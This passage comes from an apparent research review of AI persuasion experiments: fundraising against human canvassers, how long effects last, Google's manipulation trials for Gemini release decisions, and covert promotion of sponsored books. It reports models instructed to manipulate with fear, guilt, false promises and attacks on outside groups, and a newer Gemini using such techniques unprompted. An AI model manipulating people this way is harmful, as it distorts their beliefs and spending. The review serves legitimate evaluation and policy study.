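Liu and colleagues explain Claude's lead in the quiz differently. Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". When they analysed five features of its language together, only this one still helped to explain its lead, and the total number of words did not. But DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive, so a confident style can't be the whole explanation either. A quiz taker choosing between two answers may mainly want to know how sure the persuader is, whereas someone weighing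 a policy can use a longer list of reasons.

### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested behaviour in a setting that should have favoured the humans. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to raise money for the same charity. The people they tried to persuade received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after the conversation, which typically lasted about ten minutes. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

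In the June version of the paper, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a neutral conversation (interval 11.3 to 23.1), and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8). Claude's lead was 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1). The revised paper reports a lead of 14.7 pence and describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. Claude raised considerably more in both versions, but the ratio is much less certain than the lead because the canvassers' effect was small and imprecisely measured. A true effect of 3 pence would give a very different ratio from one of 12 pence.

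In the June analysis, the share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. Persuadees rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one. The largest difference was in helping people form a concrete plan to donate. Persuadees also found Claude more empathetic. These ratings may partly reflect how much they liked the conversation overall, since people who enjoy talking to someone tend to rate them highly on everything.

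### Changing minds and prompting action

A model's effect on attitudes may be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, despite Claude's success at fundraising. In the same team's earlier petition study, the versions of AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment, where AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, and 0.18 in the second.

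A standard calculation gives these correlations intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. Other results from the study support the distinction between attitudes and behaviour. In the first experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the change in their attitudes and at −0.15 with signing. The second experiment produced nearly the same pattern.

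Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who did. Supporters who have not signed need a prompt more than an argument. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the long-standing distinction in political science between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. An attitude test could therefore miss some of a model's political influence, because a model might get many more people to act on their opinions without changing those opinions.

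The choice of strategy made less difference to signing than to attitudes. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and giving information about the issue raised it by 16.2. All the strategies worked, so getting someone into the conversation at all may matter most for behaviour.

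In the petition study's first experiment, participants also gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. That increase is much smaller than the one Claude achieved for Save the Children, but the models in the petition study had been told to win signatures and were not asking for money. The two studies also used different causes, bonuses and models, so the gap doesn't measure progress in AI.

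The findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. In the petition study, the researchers compared versions of AI with one another, and a version's rank on attitudes was a poor predictor of its rank on behaviour. In the contest with canvassers, they compared AI with people, and AI did better on both measures. A large overall advantage can carry over from attitudes to behaviour even if small differences between models do not. A developer choosing between two versions of a model is comparing AI with AI, and would have to measure behaviour directly. The donation experiment tested only one model, so it provides no ranking.

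### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the persuadees again, about five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

About 15% of AI's original effect therefore remained. In the 19-model trial, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained after one month. Together, these results suggest that most of the change in people's political opinions fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. But the two studies used different models and proposals, and the September survey was not preregistered.

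AI's remaining effect may have been larger than that of humans only because its initial effect was larger. If the human effects had faded at the same rate as AI's, those of 4.7 to 9.7 points would have shrunk to 0.7 to 1.4 points, which could easily be too small to detect. The results therefore don't show that AI persuasion lasts and human persuasion does not.

How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. A political campaign that changed someone's mind in the spring would have lost most of the effect by an autumn election, and would have to reach voters again shortly before they voted. A charity or a fraudster needs to persuade a person only once, because they keep the money even if the effect fades.

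### Typed conversations with strangers

Hackenburg and colleagues first called their paper *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, then added "in text-based dialogue" to the title. The addition matters because the debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, a person could say several times as much, and an AI would have to slow down to a pace that listeners can follow. Limiting the AI's speed and length was enough to erase its lead in text, so its lead could also shrink in speech.

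The canvassers had another reason to find typing awkward, because their work depends on talking to people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which careful listening did not increase the effect of a video conversation. Those results suggest that a voice and a face may help less than people expect. They don't show how an expert would do against an AI in person, where neither could send 300 words at once.

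All the conversations took place between strangers. Outside an experiment, people often change their minds because of a friend, a doctor or a colleague, whom they trust for reasons that no debater could reproduce in 14 minutes. An AI that someone has used every day for a year may acquire some of the same trust, which the experiment also did not test. Persuadees also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that labelling a message as AI-written makes little difference, although revealing a chatbot's persuasive instructions did matter in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

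The people being persuaded were paid volunteers, and in the first three experiments they could return for up to five conversations on different proposals. The 4,055 people in those experiments had about four conversations each, so many of them were familiar with the format. In the donation experiment, participants could give away at most a £1 bonus they had just received, so persuading people to make larger or regular donations might be much harder.

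The number of people AI reaches may limit its influence more than any lack of skill. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. On this view, a mediocre advertisement that reaches ten million people can matter more than excellent conversations with ten thousand.

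## Google's manipulation trials and their use in release decisions

Academic teams and the UK AI Security Institute ran most of the experiments described so far, usually on models that were already public. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran one before approving Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, as part of its release decision. The experiment measured how far the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour.

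### The critical capability level for manipulation

The trial follows from Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for detecting dangerous abilities in its models. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Some levels cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a level for harmful manipulation.

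A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. An experiment can measure changes in belief and behaviour, but researchers can't ethically cause severe harm, so Google's experts have to judge whether those changes could lead to it. The company calls the level exploratory.

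Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level. Because it tests models only at intervals, the threshold is meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model crosses an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a plan, which usually involves safeguards. If they think the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, they may adjust the threshold instead.

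Crossing an alert threshold doesn't stop a release. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyberattack threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company then tested the model on 13 more realistic challenges. It completed none of them, and Google approved the release with safeguards.

Google can release even a model that reaches a critical level if it decides that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. One factor it may consider is whether competitors already offer a similar ability with weaker safeguards. This could matter a great deal for manipulation, because several companies' models changed opinions by broadly similar amounts in the Yale experiments. Google could therefore argue that releasing another persuasive model would add little risk.

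Version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026, did not change the definition of the manipulation level but raised the recommended protection against theft of a model at that level. Google now recommends protecting these models from dishonest insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments, because anyone who obtains a model's weights (its trained parameters) may be able to remove its safeguards. Google advises against more expensive measures, arguing that manipulation would do harm relatively slowly and that society could defend itself.

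The new version also introduced tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction and the risk that a model undermines human control, but not manipulation. A model that helped criminals cheat many people out of modest sums might therefore fall below any formal level for manipulation.

### The Gemini 3 Pro trial

Google recruited British participants through Prolific. One group discussed a topic with a Gemini model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The instructions also described manipulative techniques the model could use. The control group read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Participants rated their views before and after, and the researchers recorded whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

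Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both more effective than the flashcards on most measures, with no statistically significant difference between the two models. Google DeepMind reported that the results did not come near the alert threshold and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The model had not reached any other critical level either, so the company judged it acceptable to release.

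The trial had 610 participants, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read flashcards. The results caption gives the last two numbers "for each model", which is ambiguous. The two models probably shared the 421 participants, which would mean about 210 each. If each model had its own 421, the trial would have had more than 1,000 participants, which is hard to reconcile with the stated total.

By the sample-size formula, with the 18-point residual standard deviation used earlier, a trial with 210 people per model would reliably detect a difference of about 4.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and one with 421 per model would reliably detect a difference of about 3.5. In the 19-model trial, the newer version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 3.1 points more than the older one, an increase of more than a third. With 210 people per model, Google would more likely than not have missed an improvement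 of that size.

The actual trial was probably less sensitive, because Google reported odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes instead of average movements on the scale. If it divided participants as its researchers did in their larger study, about half of them, or roughly 105 people per model, counted towards each measure of belief. If Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the beliefs of 50% of them, Gemini 3 Pro would have had to change the beliefs of about 69% for the trial to detect the difference reliably, or about 63% if each model had 421 participants.

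The finding of no significant difference is therefore compatible with a large improvement. But the release decision depended on how Gemini 3 Pro's advantage over flashcards compared with the alert threshold. A small trial can be enough for that comparison if the advantage is far from the threshold. The report does not give the threshold as a number, so outsiders can't check how close the advantage came to it.

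The researchers also counted manipulative techniques in the transcripts and in conversations with simulated users. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when asked only to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google saw no evidence that this made the newer model more effective, and it based its conclusion about the critical level mainly on effectiveness. The trial could have missed a lot, so this is only mildly reassuring.

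An outside tester, which Google does not name, ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. This measures how often a model produces harmful text. A model could pass and still be very good at changing someone's mind, because effective persuasion can look like an ordinary, helpful conversation.

### Later Gemini models

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 using Deep Think mode, which makes the model reason for longer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the highest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold.

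At an odds ratio of 3.6, if 30% of people who read the flashcards changed their beliefs, about 61% of those who talked to Gemini would too. If only 5% of the flashcard group did, about 16% of the Gemini group would.

The model card gives neither a sample size nor a confidence interval. If the trial was about as large as the previous one and the rate in the flashcard group was 30%, an odds ratio of 3.6 would have an interval from about 2.0 to 6.5, so two models that both scored 3.6 could still differ considerably. The highest of several estimates also tends to be too high by chance, which makes it a cautious figure for a safety test but a poor one for tracking progress across models.

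For several later models, Google relied on tests of an earlier one:

- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the results for Gemini 3 Pro.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* does the same for Live Translate, a speech translation model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most generally capable model available.

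This saves repeated testing, and it is reasonable if a less capable model is also less dangerous. That assumption is doubtful for persuasion, because the smallest Llama model in the UK trial was as persuasive as GPT-4o, a far more capable model overall, once a reward model chose its replies. Relying on a test of typed conversation is also questionable for a model that speaks, though a translator mostly passes on other people's words.

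The rules for retesting have a similar weakness. Google runs the full set of tests before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats them for a later version only if that version's capabilities have improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. To decide, it considers factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and it may run quick automated versions of the safety tests. If a change in post-training made a model more persuasive without improving its other scores, Google might not repeat the human trial.

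Gemini 4 reached outside users in stages. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of cybersecurity partners would get Gemini 4 Argon first, on 30 September 2026. The framework allows Google to give a model to a few trusted testers before a full assessment if it judges the risk acceptable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, described the company's approach to the model's safety. Another model in the series, Gemini 4 Carbon, became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

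Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, compared with about four in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Both reports include independent testing. The Gemini 4 report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but none on manipulation.

### A larger study in three countries

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google published a much larger set of experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, using the methods behind the release test. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

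In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented dietary supplements. About a third of participants read one-sided flashcards. The others talked to Gemini, which the researchers had told to argue for one option. For half of these participants, they had also told it to use manipulative techniques, which they call explicit steering.

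The researchers measured efficacy through four yes-or-no outcomes:

- **Strengthened belief.** Someone who already leaned towards the favoured option, or was neutral, moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.
- **Flipped belief.** Someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.
- **Commitment in principle.** The participant agreed to sign a petition or consult an adviser.
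- **Commitment of money.** The participant gave up or risked part of a bonus, for instance by donating it or putting it into the chosen fund.

These categories are easy to explain, but they lose information about how far people moved. An opponent who moves from 49 to 51 counts as flipped, while one who moves from 5 to 45 counts as unchanged. The table gives the odds ratios for Gemini with explicit steering compared with flashcards, with 95% confidence intervals.

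| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Petition or adviser | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Money | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

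Gemini had the largest effects in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured fund, 49% moved much further towards it after talking with Gemini, compared with 17% after reading flashcards. Participants were also more willing to risk their bonus on the strategy they had chosen (62% compared with 52%). In health, Gemini was barely more effective than flashcards. Without instructions to manipulate, it was significantly less effective than flashcards at strengthening beliefs.

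Part of the contrast comes from the flashcards. In the health studies they resembled customer reviews, and 58% of the people who read them strengthened their belief. Participants also found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical subjects may have made it follow its instructions more stiffly. A low odds ratio can reflect persuasive flashcards or a dull chatbot rather than people's ability to resist manipulation about their health.

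These results also raise a doubt about the release test, which seems not to have covered finance. It measured donations and petitions, which the larger study used only for public policy. In finance, the same model reached an odds ratio of 4.76, and even the lower end of the interval is slightly above the maximum of 3.6 that Google reported in its release tests. It is unclear whether 4.76 would have crossed the alert threshold, and Google might set a different threshold for finance. But a company that finds a moderate effect in one subject has learned little about the others.

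For public policy, the larger study found a smaller effect than the release test, with no odds ratio above 2.10. The release test had only British participants, which may explain some of the difference. Some may also arise because the highest of several scores tends to overstate the true effect.

Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or sign up for something in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one country may not apply to another. However, their comparison combines people who talked to Gemini with people who read flashcards, so it shows that participants in different countries respond differently to the whole exercise, but not whether Gemini's advantage over flashcards varies by country.

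### Efficacy and propensity

Akbulut and colleagues measured Gemini's propensity to manipulate by counting how many of its replies in the policy studies contained manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, false promises and attacks on an outside group. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was explicitly instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instruction.

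Explicit steering produced more than three times as much manipulation but made little difference to the outcome. In the policy studies, 49% of opponents flipped with explicit steering and 46% without it, and none of the four outcomes differed significantly. With about 500 opponents in each group, the studies could reliably detect only differences of around nine percentage points or more, so explicit steering may still have had a small advantage.

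The pattern was less clear in finance and health. Explicit steering was significantly more effective on one belief measure in finance and on both in health. These three were the only significant differences among the 12 outcomes across all three subjects. The researchers measured propensity only in the policy studies, so they can't say how much more manipulative explicit steering made Gemini in finance or health. They conclude that propensity does not *consistently* predict efficacy, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are unrelated.

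People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations. Gemini may, for example, have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. No technique was significantly associated with behaviour.

The measure of propensity is also unreliable in borderline cases. The language model that identified the techniques agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set made up mainly of borderline cases. On the harder set, experts' agreement score was 0.15 with the language model and −0.05 with laypeople, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If people cannot agree on what counts as an appeal to guilt, a difference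 of a few percentage points in propensity between two models may mean very little.

Simulated conversations also exaggerated propensity. With explicit steering, 64.5% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique when another language model played the participant, about twice the rate with real people. The conditions ranked in the same order, so simulations may be useful for comparing instructions, but their absolute rates do not apply to real people.

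Efficacy and propensity are still worth measuring separately. A model that often tries to frighten people into a decision treats them badly even when it fails. Someone running a propaganda campaign may still benefit from a model that scores zero on propensity, if it changes minds with well-chosen facts. Google's critical level covers only the danger of such misuse, so an increase in propensity was not a major factor in the decision on Gemini 3 Pro.

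### What others require

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction from Google. Under its original Preparedness Framework, it could not deploy a model that still rated "high" for persuasion after safeguards. The April 2025 version limits tracked risks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

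Persuasion does not fit these criteria well. Experiments can measure it, but a slow change in public opinion is not sudden, and its harm is hard to count in deaths or dollars. OpenAI now deals with it mainly through usage rules and monitoring after release.

Anthropic has published experiments on how persuasive its models are, but it has not made persuasion a condition of release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Some of the strongest evidence since then concerns Anthropic's own Claude models.

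The EU's code of practice goes further than either company's policy, requiring providers of the most capable models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed it. It describes the danger as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Providers must decide whether the risk is acceptable before they put a model on the market, but they set the risk levels themselves.

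The EU's AI Act separately bans certain manipulative practices. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only when a practice causes significant harm or is likely to. Their experiments measure much smaller effects, such as a lost bonus, partly because deliberately causing significant harm would be unethical.

None of these rules requires human participants. The EU code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations but lets the provider choose among several methods, including question sets, simulations and studies with people. Even Google's framework does not specify a human trial, so the company could switch to automated tests without breaking its own rules. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) already reports an automated test for manipulation.

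### Whether persuasion should hold up a release

One argument for testing models before release is that monitoring them afterwards has limits. A company can detect a network of fake accounts or a request for propaganda, but it can't easily tell from a transcript whether someone's beliefs have changed or whether the change will harm them. People who have been manipulated may not know it, so they are unlikely to complain. And once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or add safeguards later.

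A model can also become more persuasive through post-training alone, as GPT-4o seems to have done. A company that tests only coding, reasoning and knowledge might not notice this change until after release.

One argument against delaying a model's release is that persuasion has to reach people and hold their attention to cause harm, and most of its effect on political attitudes fades within months. A delay would also do little if people could use an equally persuasive competitor. These arguments are stronger for political opinion than for fraud, which only has to succeed once.

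Another objection is that efficacy tests can't separate harmful influence from good explanation. Models in the UK trial persuaded people most when told to use facts and evidence. A strict limit on persuasive effect could penalise a model for explaining vaccine safety convincingly. Measuring propensity as well should help, but only if researchers can identify manipulation more reliably than they do now.

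The most serious difficulty is choosing the threshold. In cybersecurity, testers can see whether a model completes a realistic attack. No comparable evidence links a particular odds ratio in a ten-minute conversation to severe harm in society, so Google has to choose a number by judgement and can revise it later. It has already recalibrated its test for weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the old alert threshold, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the revised one, which Google says better reflects real-world harm. The revision may well have been an improvement, but outsiders can't judge an unpublished threshold for manipulation in the same way.

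The evidence supports measuring persuasion before release more clearly than it supports blocking a model over a small increase, which may not matter much in practice. Under the earlier assumptions, testing about 200 people per model would reliably detect a rise in persuasive effect from 10 points to 15. A trial of roughly the size Google used could therefore warn of sudden increases, provided it covered subjects such as finance and Google published the threshold for a warning beforehand.

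## Where the experiments agree and where they differ

The researchers behind the main experiments measured different outcomes against different comparison groups, so no one can rank the results by size alone.

| Experiment | Participants | Models | Comparison group | Outcome | Immediate effect | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues on conspiracies | 2,190, later corrected to 2,044 | GPT-4 Turbo | Neutral chat | Belief, 0–100 | −16.8 and −12.3 points | No detectable fading after two months |
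| Argyle and colleagues on message types | 3,681 | GPT-4 | Message or chat about board games | Policy attitude, as a share of the scale | 2.5 to 4 points | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues on 19 models | 42,357 | 19 | No persuasive conversation | Policy attitude, 0–100 | 1.2 to 11.8 points, depending on the model | 36% to 42% left after one month |
| Voter experiments in three countries | 5,954 | GPT, DeepSeek and others | Chatbot for the rival candidate | Candidate preference, 0–100 | Gap of 2.9 points (US), 10.0 (Canada), 9.9 (Poland) | US gap of about 0.75 points after six weeks, not clearly above zero |
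| Yale comparison of companies' models | 19,145 | 7 | No political material | Share on the chatbot's side | About 12 to 20 percentage points | None |
| Google's three-country study | 10,101 | Gemini 3 Pro | One-sided flashcards | Yes-or-no measures of belief and behaviour | Odds ratios of 1.04 to 4.76 | None reported |
| Hackenburg and colleagues on petitions | 14,779 | Several leading models | Neutral chat | Signing a real petition | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | None reported |
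| Hackenburg and colleagues on expert persuaders, attitudes | 4,055 | 6 | Neutral chat | Policy attitude, 0–100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| The same study, donations | 2,888 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Neutral chat | Share of a £1 bonus donated | 21.3 pence | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

The policy results from the 19-model trial and the expert-persuader study are the easiest to compare, because both studies used British adults, ratings from 0 to 100 and a control group. The conspiracy experiment used a similar scale, but its participants all began as believers, with ratings around 80, so their ratings had more room to fall than rise.

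The voter gaps are roughly twice one chatbot's effect, the Yale figures count the people on the chatbot's side, and Google's odds ratios measure only Gemini's effect beyond that of the flashcards. Converting the Yale or Google results into points on a slider would require the individual ratings.

Results also depend on participants' initial views. In the 19-model trial, conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. An experiment that includes only people who disagree with the model's position should therefore find a larger effect than one that assigns positions at random, even with the same model.

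Two experiments with nearly the same procedure can also give quite different results. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, lowered belief by 7.9 points more than the control condition (5.4 to 10.4). About 12% of participants crossed the midpoint into scepticism, compared with 27% in the first study of 2024. The theories and participants differed, so this doesn't show that Claude was less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo. For the same reason, the table can't show whether models are becoming more persuasive, which would require testing old and new models in the same experiment.

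The experiments agree that a short conversation with a model told to persuade usually changes people's answers straight away. They also agree that making a case works better than drawing out the listener's views, and that using personal details about the listener adds little.

### Conversations and single messages

The 19-model trial found that conversations moved opinion about three points more than 200-word messages did. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage in two preregistered experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 and 1,819 American adults. One concerned immigration, and the other concerned how far schools should limit teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position in one of four ways:

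- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and politics;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling method in which GPT-4 asked questions and offered no new arguments, so that participants would persuade themselves.

The researchers predicted that persuasion would increase in that order, but the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on views on immigration. The most similar strategy in the 19-model trial also came last. Participants' willingness to vote for a candidate who shared GPT-4's position rose by about as much as their attitudes changed, but moving closer to their opponents on policy did not reliably make them respect those opponents more.

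Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they should have noticed a three-point advantage for conversation. But all their effects were small. In the British trial, conversation increased the effect of a message by roughly half. The same increase on a three-point effect would be 1.5 points, at the limit of what the American experiments could detect, so the two results may be compatible.

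Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of interaction, so they checked that the core arguments were much the same in every version, but the British trial did not hold content constant. Together, the results suggest that conversation helps mainly because it lets the model say more, not because the exchange itself is persuasive.

### AI and human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. This seems to contradict the 2026 experiments, in which AI beat even champion debaters.

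Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of its outcome put the studies on a common scale. The result, called Hedges' g, was 0.02 in AI's favour (−0.05 to 0.09). If ratings have a standard deviation of 24.5 points, as in the pilot data used earlier, that is a lead of about half a point. With the same standard deviation, AI's 8.2-point lead over ordinary people in the expert-persuader study would be a g of about 0.33, far above the interval.

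The studies that went into the average explain much of this difference. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven estimates compared single messages of at most 500 words, which gave AI little chance to benefit from producing a lot of material quickly. In the 2026 experiments, AI also lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed. Two of the 12 estimates used participants' ratings of how effective a message seemed instead of measuring persuasion directly.

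The results also varied widely, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The average can therefore be zero even if AI is more persuasive in some settings and people are in others. Nearly half of the participants came from one study, so the average also depends heavily on that study's design.

The researchers tested whether the model, format and subject explained the variation. When they considered all three together, interactive formats favoured AI more than single messages did. But they warn that fitting so many factors to 12 estimates can produce patterns by chance. In the same analysis, the GPT-3 models ranked above the GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

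The meta-analysis is a reasonable summary of the earlier research but a poor guide to how current models perform in long conversations. Someone deciding whether to release a new model should give more weight to the 2026 experiments, because they tested recent models in the format that suits AI best.

### Why conspiracy beliefs stayed changed

The effect of the conspiracy conversations had not detectably faded after two months, while policy conversations in the 19-model trial had lost about 60% of their effect after one month. The longer follow-up in the expert-persuader study therefore can't fully explain why political effects seem to fade more. Researchers have suggested several explanations, but no experiment has tested them against one another.

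Everyday life may keep pushing political opinions back to where they were. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. The conversation made them feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had gone a week later. The researchers had expected this, because people form such attitudes over years and the media presumably reinforce them daily. The result fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because the experiment did not vary what participants saw during the week.

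If continued exposure causes beliefs to return, beliefs about events still in the news should return faster than beliefs about the moon landing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied theories about current events, which would be a good setting for this comparison.

The kind of belief may also affect how long persuasion lasts. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and one good piece of evidence can permanently undermine it. Opinions on the pension age depend on values and many separate considerations, so a new fact may count only while people remember it. Participants in the conspiracy experiment also chose the theory and supplied their own reasons for believing it. In the political trials, the researchers chose the policy, and some participants may not have cared much about it. No one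 has tested whether either difference affects how long people stay persuaded.

Researchers have some evidence on a fourth explanation, how carefully people think. One long-standing theory is that opinions last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that AI's long, rapid messages might leave less time for this, so AI's effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders. But AI's effects did not fade faster. Five to ten months later, AI had kept 14% of its effect and people had kept 5%, and AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive (0.5 to 2.4). These percentages are imprecise, and the comparison is between AI and people, so we can learn little from it about conspiracies and politics. A direct test would have the same model discuss a conspiracy theory and a policy with the same people, then survey them about both on the same dates.

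### Paid participants and realism

Almost all of these experiments paid people to take part, so participants may have given the chatbots more attention than a political chatbot would normally get. In the 19-model trial, participants earned their full fee after two turns but continued for an average of seven, so they evidently found the conversations interesting enough to continue. However, they had already set aside time for a study, and the trial can't show how many people would start such a conversation on their own.

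Hackenburg and colleagues compared their petition results with those of other randomised experiments. Talking with AI increased signing by about as much as face-to-face canvassing and direct messages had in field studies, and often by more. The comparison probably overstates AI's relative effectiveness, because a canvasser has to stop passers-by who have no reason to listen.

Participants may also report a change of opinion to please the researchers. Effects that last for months count against this explanation, and so does the comparison with human persuaders. People who talked with a human debater could guess the study's purpose about as easily as people who talked with an AI, so a wish to please can't easily explain why the AI changed opinions more. It could still inflate the results for both groups relative to a neutral chat.

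A third objection is that participants did not choose the conversation the way people choose to ask a chatbot something in daily life. Many also took part several times. In the expert-persuader study, AI already led in people's first session, and its lead was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. But everyone in those subgroups had agreed to join a study, and people who would refuse may respond differently.

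These objections cast more doubt on the size of an effect than on comparisons within an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which effects among paid online participants correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. If a new model is much more persuasive than an old one among paid participants, it will probably be more persuasive elsewhere too, but it is far less certain how many votes or purchases it would change.

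### Choosing a book with a chatbot

People have their own reasons to talk with an AI when they shop. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to browse a real catalogue and choose a book to receive. In two preregistered experiments, software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with one of five leading models.

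| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

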